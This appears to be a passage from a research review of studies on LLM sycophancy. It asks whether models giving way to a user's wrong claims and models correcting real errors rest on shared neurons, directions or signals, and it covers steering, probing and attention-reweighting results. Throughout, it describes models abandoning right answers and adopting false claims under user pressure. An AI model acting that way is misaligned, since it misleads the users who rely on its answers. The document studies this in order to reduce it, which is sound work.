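Random selection is a weak comparison, though. Both scores measure the change from a run with no second message, so a neuron could enter both lists because it responds to any second message, or because it raises or lowers the probability of particular answer words, whatever prompted the change. In three of the four models, the final layer had the most top-scoring neurons, and neurons there act directly on the choice of words. Gemma had the largest overlap without such a peak, so this can't be the whole explanation. A neutral second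 message, such as a request to repeat the answer, would have been a fairer baseline.

Ma and colleagues used cross-patching to check that the components matter. They ran a model without a second message but replaced the activations of the top-scoring components with those from a run that included one. On PopQA, replacing 5,000 components reproduced 63 to 85 per cent of the message's effect, while random sets of the same size reproduced almost none. They point out that this tests each behaviour separately and does not show whether the two share a mechanism.

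*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports a more direct test. Its researchers identified a tiny set of weights in open models that supports following a user's false claim, and set those weights to zero. They did not use other kinds of updating to choose the weights. The models largely kept their other abilities but became less responsive to several other kinds of information, including corrections from reliable sources. This is good evidence that giving way and correcting errors depend partly on the same weights, although some other set of weights might affect only one of them.

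The same study also suggests that giving way depends little on who will read the answer. The researchers told four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A user's wrong claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases. If the models gave way mainly to please the user, the shift should have been smaller when only the grader would see the answer.

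### Steering along one direction

Ma and colleagues also compared the average shift in a model's activations after an unsupported suggestion with the average shift after an accurate note. The cosine similarity between the two shifts, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all 16 combinations of model and test.

Two directions can have a positive cosine even if they represent nothing in common, because activations in different dimensions tend to vary together. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026; a different Lee from the one behind DASH) measured a cosine of 0.785 between a direction for changing right answers and one for changing wrong answers. Lee then shuffled the labels, so that the directions no longer described either behaviour, still got cosines of 0.6 to 0.9, and withdrew the measurement. Ma and colleagues built their directions differently, so the result doesn't carry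 over exactly. But both of their directions include the effect of receiving a second message, which would by itself raise the cosine.

If two directions overlap, a researcher can remove the shared part from each and steer with what remains. Ma and colleagues tried this orthogonalised steering on TruthfulQA in 36 settings, which varied the model, the components and the aim. They call a setting selective if the model gives way no more often than before (the break rate) and accepts more notes (the fix rate), both neutral ones and ones in the user's voice. Removing the shared part raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10. Judging by the published percentages, however, each of the two fix rates rose by only one question out of 120 in six of those ten settings. Gemma's best result came when the shared part was not removed. Steering its attention heads lowered the break rate by 10.3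 points and raised the fix rate by 6.2 points for neutral notes and 9.9 for notes in the user's voice.

The researchers suggest that behaviours with less overlap are easier to improve selectively. Their results across tests partly support this, since overlap was smallest on PopQA, one of the two tests where joint training worked for three of the four models. Their results across models show the opposite pattern. On TruthfulQA, Gemma had the largest overlap and five selective settings after orthogonalisation, while Qwen3 had the smallest overlap and only one selective setting.

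Steering has separated some related behaviours more cleanly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses one direction for agreeing with a user who is wrong and another for agreeing with a user who is right. Steering Qwen3-30B along the first changed sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement almost untouched. But before steering, only 6.2 per cent of the model's outputs correctly agreed with true claims, so there was little genuine agreement to lose. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) says that earlier studies of such directions, including *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, report no control for overfitting, which it considers necessary when estimating a direction from the usual number of examples.

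### Giving the model room to reason

Lee argues that the conflict between resisting pressure and correcting errors comes partly from tests that cut the model's reply short. Lee tested three Qwen3 models, with extended reasoning switched off, and OLMo-2 7B. Each model answered a four-option question with a single letter and no working. The user then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replied freely up to a fixed length limit, and Lee read its final choice from the probabilities of the four letters.

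The table shows the four comparisons that used the same questions with short and long limits. The odds ratios follow from the published rates.

| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Break rate | Fix rate | Change in accuracy (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 | 1.9 |
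| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 | 26.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 | 2.1 |

When allowed longer replies, the Qwen models fixed far more errors, while their break rates rose by at most 5.2 points. OLMo changed much less. The Qwen models' odds ratios rose roughly three- to fourfold, so the longer replies must have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

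The models gave their first answers without any working, so a long reply to the challenge was their first chance to reason about the question. Asking them to answer again without challenging them might have produced many of the same corrections, but the study didn't test this.

Unfinished reasoning was also associated with more abandoned right answers. Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 38.7 per cent of its right answers when the limit cut its reply off, and 12.4 per cent when it finished. But the hardest questions probably led to the longest replies, which would account for some of the difference.

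Lee then tested whether the same internal signal precedes fixes and breaks. Lee trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations between the challenge and the reply, using only wrong first answers, to predict which ones the model would correct and which it would keep. Lee then applied the probe to right first answers to predict which ones the model would abandon. If one tendency drives both kinds of change, a probe trained on fixes should help predict breaks.

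The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen abandoned answer above a randomly chosen kept one. Guessing scores 0.5. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B's confidence in its first answer scored 0.747, and adding the probe raised this by 0.032 to 0.066, depending on the layer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the probe's gain was not distinguishable from zero at any layer. The gain also disappeared for Qwen3-8B (previously up to 0.081) and OLMo (previously up to 0.032). Lee recorded the activations before the reply began, so they were the same under both limits, and the difference must come from what the model then wrote.

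The lost gain is weaker evidence for two separate tendencies than the original gain was for a shared one, because long reasoning might make the outcome hard to predict from any earlier state. The Qwen3-4B results are some evidence against that explanation. With long replies, a probe trained directly on right answers, using activations from before the first answer, still improved the prediction of breaks by 0.044. Breaks therefore remained partly predictable, though not from the signal that had predicted fixes. On OLMo, even the direct probe added nothing with long replies, in a run with only 58 abandoned answers. The lost gain there is weak evidence, so the case for two separate tendencies rests mainly on Qwen3-4B.

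Lee could not use steering to reduce breaks alone. Steering along one direction cut Qwen3-4B's break rate from 6.1 per cent to zero, but it also cut the fix rate from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing the part of that direction shared with the direction for wrong answers, much as Ma and colleagues had done, produced the same trade-off. Lee also tried applying steering towards keeping the answer only when a second predictor judged the answer right. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the true correctness of each answer was used instead of the predictor's judgement. The limit here was the model's ability to identify its own errors, since the predictor's AUROC was only 0.81.

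The steered models in these Qwen experiments answered immediately instead of replying freely, so steering has not been tried on Qwen under the conditions in which Lee finds giving way and correcting errors to be separate. Lee concludes that the two behaviours act as one tendency when a model cannot finish its reasoning, and as separate tendencies when it can.

### Naming an answer

Lee's challenge didn't suggest another answer, whereas the pressure in Ma and colleagues' experiments always included a specific wrong answer. *Not One Belief* shows how much this difference matters. Its main experiment asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 short trivia questions, 119 of which the model first answered correctly, and varied only the user's next message. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

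| User's next message | Break rate | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, briefly | 10% | 5% |
| Says the answer is wrong and names no other | 60% | 15% |
| States a wrong answer | 65% | 1% |
| States the right answer | 8% | 70% |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 13% | 80% |

The low fix rate after a bare objection doesn't establish that giving way and correcting errors are separate tendencies, because fixing an error also requires having the right answer. A model with a single tendency to change its answers would produce the same pattern if it had no better answer. Telling the model the right answer supplies what was missing, and also telling it that it was wrong then adds little.

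Retrieved evidence had a similar effect. When a model was still wrong after being asked once to answer again, the researcher inserted a sentence from a reference document. Across four models, the best-ranked sentence that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 per cent of these errors, while the best-ranked sentence without it corrected 2 to 12 per cent. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly, from 100 per cent to between 30 and 78 per cent.

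This could mean that the components Ma and colleagues found simply copy an answer from the latest message, but their results don't fit that explanation well. The overlap between neurons was smallest on PopQA, where the notes often state the answer outright, and larger in every model on EX-FEVER, where they usually don't.

Models also differ in how closely giving way and correcting errors are linked. On the 200 trivia questions, Phi-4 and Llama-3-8B accepted right answers about equally often, fixing 50 and 48 errors. But when the user disagreed and proposed a wrong answer, Phi-4 gave up only 8 right answers and Llama gave up 56. Phi-4 may simply have had more factual knowledge and so detected which suggestions were false. Either way, a model can accept corrections without accepting wrong suggestions as readily. All these conversations asked for short answers, and *Not One Belief* leaves open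 whether step-by-step reasoning would repair the same mistakes.

### Treating pressure and evidence separately

A developer may be able to separate giving way from correcting errors without finding a separate mechanism for each, by changing how much influence each part of the prompt has. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for doing this, called SPAE, and a test called CoPE-Bench. In one test question, the model gives 1995 as the date of the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland. An altered passage supports 1987, and the user adds that a professor said 2010. The test counts 1987 as correct because it measures whether a model follows the supplied information over an unsupported opinion.

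Each question appears in six versions: alone, with a right or wrong opinion, with a passage that agrees or conflicts with the model's answer, and with a wrong opinion and a conflicting passage together. SPAE runs the model twice. On the first run, the model quotes the words that express an opinion about the answer and the words in the passage that bear on the question. On the second, the method changes how much attention the model pays to each. If the opinion has a share s of the attention, multiplying its weight by α changes the share to

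αs / (1 − (1 − α)s).

With α = 0.3, a share of 50 per cent falls to 23 per cent. The method then increases the share of the quoted evidence, up to a ceiling. It does not change the model's parameters.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B. The first comparison method rewrites the prompt to filter it, and the second gives all supplied context more influence on word choice.

| Method | Follows the user's wrong answer | Follows the conflicting passage |
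|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Filtering the prompt (S2A) | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| More weight on context (CAD) | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| SPAE | 6.0% | 60.2% |
| SPAE applied to random words | 30.2% | 42.0% |

The two comparison methods show the familiar trade-off between the two measures, while SPAE improves both. Applying the same adjustment to random words made both measures worse, so SPAE's success depends on choosing the right words. Accuracy also held up when the opinion or the passage agreed with the model's first answer.

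He and colleagues repeated the test, giving the model the opinion and passage after it had answered. They scored each model by subtracting its rate of following the user from its rate of following the passage. Their own implementation of orthogonalised steering raised this difference by 0 to 4.5 points across five models. A plain instruction to follow supplied information, and to treat a reported belief as no evidence, raised it by 13 to 32 points. SPAE did best on every model. Unlike this plain instruction, the earlier ones that mentioned only the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

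These results don't establish that a model handles pressure and evidence through different processes. SPAE changes what reaches the model's later layers, so it could work even if a single process then weighed both. It would also have trouble when a user's opinion and argument come in the same sentence, as they often do in conversation. Because He and colleagues score only questions that the model first answered correctly, a model that follows the conflicting passage is adopting an altered fact, not fixing an error.

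### How far the findings conflict

The evidence for and against a shared basis comes largely from different conditions. Ma and colleagues computed their component scores from the probabilities of fixed answers, with no reasoning before the answer. This resembles the short replies in which Lee also found a shared signal. Both studies include Qwen3-8B, so a difference between models is not the only possible explanation for their conclusions.

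Lee also uses "correction" differently from Ma and colleagues. In Lee's experiments, the model corrected itself after an expression of doubt that gave no reasons, while in Ma and colleagues' it accepted an accurate note. Lee's results separate giving way from finding one's own errors when replies are long, but they don't show whether giving way is also separate from accepting someone else's evidence. That second distinction matters more for training against sycophancy. A test would need to combine sound and unsound arguments with full replies, then look for signals or components shared by giving way and accepting evidence.

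Even a large overlap would not make the behaviours inseparable. A model uses many of the same neurons even for unrelated answers. Steering along one fixed direction is also much less precise than training, which can adjust each parameter separately. Joint preference training often improved both behaviours in the same models where Ma and colleagues found the overlap.
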